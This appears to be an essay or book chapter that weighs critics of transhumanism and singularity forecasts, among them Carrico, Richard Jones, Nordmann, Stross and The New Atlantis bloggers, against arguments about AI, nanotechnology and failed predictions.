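Carrico did not deny that technology would bring big changes. In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), he used "superlative" to mean treating technology as if it developed by itself and had sublime importance. He thought this encouraged groupthink, obedience to authority and contempt for the body. His main objection was political. He argued that talk about distant machines distracts people from the technology already affecting them and suggests that they have no say in what happens next.

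Nick Tarleton, who defended the singularity in the comments, admitted that dismissing whatever sounds religious usually works, but said that "reality is under no obligation to always conform" to that rule. He complained that Carrico kept refusing to answer the largely technical question of whether a small group could build a powerful AI or a nanofactory. Carrico replied that monks who debate how many angels fit on a pinhead also have technical discussions, some of them brilliant, and that nobody has to join the monastery to judge them. Another critic added that nobody had demonstrated either technology to the satisfaction of the wider intellectual world.

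The comparison with angels relies on our already knowing that angels don't exist. Carrico needed a technical argument for thinking that superintelligence was more like an angel than an atomic bomb. Another commenter asked in what year it would first have been useful to discuss nuclear weapons in public. The discovery of fission came in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima, so waiting until everyone was convinced would have left very little time. Tarleton had the stronger argument, although the wider world's doubts gave outsiders good reason not to take his word for it.

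Some of Carrico's criticism also didn't apply to everyone he was arguing with. In another Amor Mundi exchange, a sympathetic reader agreed that libertarian ideologues were common and frustrating in transhumanist circles. But he wasn't one himself, so an attack on libertarianism gave him no reason to change his mind about AI.

Carrico's best argument, in *Nanosantalogical Feasibility* (2007), was that enthusiasts often start from a reasonable claim, such as that the mind isn't supernatural and science should be able to explain it, and then jump to the claim that people will build an artificial mind within 20 years. Michael Anissimov had made a similar jump when he asked how living things could fail to validate Drexler's ideas, since Drexler was only talking about "artificial, programmable ribosomes". Carrico pointed out that the word "artificial" covers everything that nobody had yet done.

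### One fixed vision

Richard Jones complained instead that transhumanists had too little imagination. In 2007, answering people who sometimes accused him of wanting to limit the imagination, he wrote that transhumanists had "just one fixed vision of the future" and that it was beginning to show its age. He could explain their attachment to molecular manufacturing only as a mixture of groupthink and wishful thinking.

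Carrico, who quoted these remarks with approval, had noticed the same thing. He found the same vision, and mostly the same people, in Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) and in Damien Broderick's *The Spike*, published about twelve years later. Regis had profiled Drexler, the cryonics company Alcor and a society for colonising space. A blogger for The New Atlantis who read Regis's book in early 2010 agreed that these people had laid the groundwork for much of the futurism of the time.

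But a vision can stay the same because it is right, so how believers responded to bad news matters more. Drexler had replaced his free-floating assembler with a factory by 1992. Yudkowsky had gone from trying to bring about the singularity as soon as possible to fearing it. Kurzweil fits Jones's description much better. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expected human-level AI by 2029, nanorobots linking brains to computers in the 2030s, and a singularity in 2045. The 2029 date looks far more reasonable than it did in 2007, but the nanorobot prediction does not, and anyone who still accepts all the predictions together is ignoring that difference.

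Jones also criticised the movement on technical grounds. In *Transhumanism*, a post introducing a collection of his essays, he called it "technically wrong" before he called it "ideologically suspect". Whether the technical charge is correct doesn't depend on how open-minded transhumanists are.

### Nordmann's grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity*, the harshest article in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue on the singularity, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) accused the idea's supporters of sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking and irresponsibility. He began with his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power arrive, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, mostly in computing. He argued that the famous graph of productivity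 shooting upwards after 1750 showed the spread of capitalism, and that economic growth isn't the same as technical progress.

One of his readers replied with a list of dozens of inventions from Nordmann's lifetime, from pacemakers to satellites. Nordmann was also wrong to say that deaths from stroke had continued "practically unabated". In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from stroke fell by about three quarters between 1960 and 2006. He was closer to the truth about cancer. The same reader's more important point was that an intelligence explosion requires an AI that can improve itself, not a history of accelerating progress. Nordmann hardly discussed whether anyone could build such an AI, so the example of his grandmother counts against Kurzweil's graphs but not against Good's argument.

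Nordmann used communication between brains and computers as an example of foolish extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the rate would match speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took great concentration, and that sending bits faster would require much more knowledge of how thoughts relate to events in the brain.

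In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded 62 words a minute from the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of illness. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and the computer got nearly a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. So the forecast was too optimistic. But Nordmann had misjudged the obstacle, because the team decoded the woman's attempts to move her mouth and didn't need a theory of thought.

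Nordmann's best argument was that scientists are hard on extravagant claims in their own field but have to trust one another in projects that combine several fields. A physicist has to believe what the neuroscientist promises, and both want the project to succeed. Nordmann thought this was how "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". The same reliance on trust could develop just as easily among transhumanists, since a programmer who found the AI argument convincing usually had to take Drexler's chemistry on trust.

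Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, had already described another way for a speculation to gain credibility without evidence. Someone reasonably says that if people could stop ageing, then withholding the treatment might amount to murder. But the "if" is soon forgotten, and anyone who doubts that the treatment is coming is accused of siding with death.

### Fyodorov and the argument from origins

A week after publishing his three arguments against the singularity, Charles Stross wrote a second post about where the idea came from. He traced it to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian. Fyodorov taught that humanity's common task was to use science to bring all its ancestors back to life, and to settle other planets to make room for them.

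Most of the LessWrong readers in *\[LINK\] Charlie Stross* found Stross's history interesting and his argument weak. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. Another pointed out that the Enlightenment owed a lot to the Reformation, which began with Martin Luther, who was viciously antisemitic. A third said that Fyodorov would matter only if modern transhumanists shared his mistakes. One reader noticed that Stross never said whether the singularity was false, and took the post as an invitation to chat. That reading seems fair, since Stross had said only that he wanted to raise awareness of one of the singularity's roots.

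Konstantin Tsiolkovsky is an even better counterexample. As a teenager he studied in the Moscow library where Fyodorov worked, and Fyodorov helped him find books. His rocket equation, which was Drexler's favourite precedent, would be just as correct even if he had hoped to fill other planets with the resurrected dead.

The origin of a belief matters when the only evidence for a claim is that people believe it. If people expect to upload their minds because they are afraid of dying, the number who expect it is very weak evidence about what computers will be able to do. But their fear has no bearing on whether their arguments are sound.

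The same LessWrong discussion included an abstract in which Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord called the singularity a matter of faith. A reader objected that people who rely on faith think they don't need evidence, whereas supporters of the singularity think they need it and have it. They might be wrong, but that would be an ordinary mistake. Another reader was evidently willing to judge a critic's claim by its source, and called Selmer Bringsjord "a complete joke" because of an unrelated argument he had made about computing and soap films.

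Transhumanists themselves have accepted much of the history. Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, agreed about the roots but called it a "tired old strawman" to say that transhumanists think technology decides everything. Sherbert (2024) argues in a doctoral dissertation that transhumanism is Christian ideology in secular dress. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru group transhumanism with several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* discusses whether the label is informative.

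In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, describes the movement's outlook as an ideology of technological salvation. His book is more useful than most for judging the movement's predictions because he also gives physical reasons to doubt them, such as the radiation and poisonous soil that settlers would face on Mars.

It isn't clear how strong the resemblance is. Charles Rubin, a political scientist who blogged for The New Atlantis, opposed transhumanism but denied that it was a religion. He wrote that biblical religion is about a God who expects things of people, and that it teaches humility, whereas transhumanism is about pride. He compared confusing them to treating Coke as a substitute for red wine because both are dark and drinkable. One of his readers replied with a list of parallels, including a super-AI as the saviour or destroyer and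 freezing heads as the approved way to treat the dead.

Even if the resemblance is strong, a devoted following is only weak evidence against a prediction, because a machine that really could stop ageing would also attract people who want to live forever. If 80 percent of false predictions of this kind attract such a following, and 60 percent of true ones do, then a prediction you had given a 20 percent chance before you heard about its followers would now have about a 16 percent chance.

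### Anissimov and The New Atlantis

Transhumanists used the argument from religion too. In November 2009 Anissimov attacked the bloggers of The New Atlantis, assuming they were religious. He wrote that they wanted the same thing he did but expected to get it by magic. One of them replied that calling an argument religious doesn't refute it, and that they had never appealed to religion. Anissimov admitted in the comments that his post wasn't a refutation and that he hadn't yet read anything memorable on their blog.

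Yudkowsky joined in and challenged them to name one paper by their side that engaged with advanced transhumanist writers, among whom he listed himself. They named several of Rubin's, and Yudkowsky conceded that a 2008 book chapter seemed "reasonably engaged". Such specific requests were rarely met in these exchanges. Early in 2010 Anissimov credited The New Atlantis, and Rubin in particular, with helping him see a serious problem in transhumanist thinking. That October, when he was the Singularity Institute's media director, he wrote a long rebuke to transhumanists who simply waited for technology to save them, which drew a delighted response on the sceptical blog Weird Things.

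The exchange later became less polite. In 2011 malware infected Anissimov's website, and *Transhumanist Tech Failures* mocked him for predicting total technical mastery when he couldn't keep his blog running. Anissimov replied that he had always stressed that technology fails. In the next post, *The Disinformation Campaign of Transhumanist “Caution”*, the same blogger accused him, Yudkowsky and Bostrom of writing about risk mainly to ease other transhumanists' consciences. Anissimov wrote a post with a jibe at the bloggers, then removed the jibe and finally deleted the whole post. The New Atlantis published a saved copy and complained of "silent censorship".

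The post about the deletions also made a technical argument. The blogger, who had studied computer science, wrote that anyone who knew the basics would laugh at the idea of guaranteeing that highly complex software will be "friendly". Goertzel had expressed a similar doubt, and it deserved an answer. But the blogger had spent his two previous posts mostly on mockery, and by the time he made the argument the two men were quarrelling about malware and deleted posts. The bloggers also disagreed about whether a singularity was possible, but they all believed it would be bad, so they had a motive for their criticism just as Anissimov had one for his hopes. Jones worked on soft materials and argued for soft nanotechnology. If having a motive were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit the arguments on both sides.

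### Slipping dates and small audiences

An outsider can still look at the believers' habits, such as whether they listen to criticism, to decide how far to trust their judgement on arguments he can't check. A commenter on Amor Mundi claimed that the movement's mailing lists ignored experts or shouted them down. That doesn't describe LessWrong very well, since its readers made Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute one of the most popular posts on the site. But Yudkowsky was still using a version of the nanotechnology scenario nine years after leplen had objected to it there, though he may simply have been unconvinced by the objection.

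Another resemblance is the response to failed forecasts. Carrico complained that the date for human-level AI was "always deferred yet curiously never revoked". Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, and Carrico was still hearing "twenty years" in 2007.

One of his readers passed on a joke told about AI researchers around 1992. Nasruddin takes a shah's gold and promises to teach a donkey to talk within 25 years. He tells his worried friends that by then the shah, the donkey or he himself will be dead. The joke is about forecasts that nobody will be around to check, but ChatGPT, which can hold a conversation, came out in 2022, only about five years after a 25-year deadline set in 1992.

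Surveys of experts don't show the pattern Carrico described, either. Their median dates have hardly moved since 2011, so the expected wait has become about 15 years shorter. If forecasters were choosing dates out of a wish to live forever, they would tend to predict AI just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this tendency in the 95 predictions they collected in 2012 and didn't find it.

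Molecular manufacturing disappointed its believers much more. *“Disappointment in the Future”?*, by a cryonics supporter who had also waited for space colonies, warned younger readers that people "don't live very long". He still supported cryonics, but wanted the movement to quietly drop Drexler and concentrate on better brain preservation, which people could work on straight away. *Cryonics and Technological Inevitability* makes a similar case against assuming that a technology must arrive. Like *Think Twice*, it uses the example of the hot-air balloon, and it adds that the Romans would have had a military use for one. Joseph Montgolfier got the idea from embers rising above a fire while he was wondering how to storm Gibraltar. These warnings were good advice for anyone planning a life around Drexler's machines, though they don't show that the machines are impossible.

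The size of the audience matters too, because a mistake can survive for years if nobody qualified is reading. In 2007 Jones thought transhumanists didn't realise how few informed people outside their circles found the full version of molecular manufacturing plausible. Few outsiders had examined either prediction closely at the time. Thousands of researchers, several governments and some very sceptical economists now study whether AI can speed up its own development. Molecular manufacturing still has a tiny audience, and nobody else has yet repeated the Ottawa firm's experiments.
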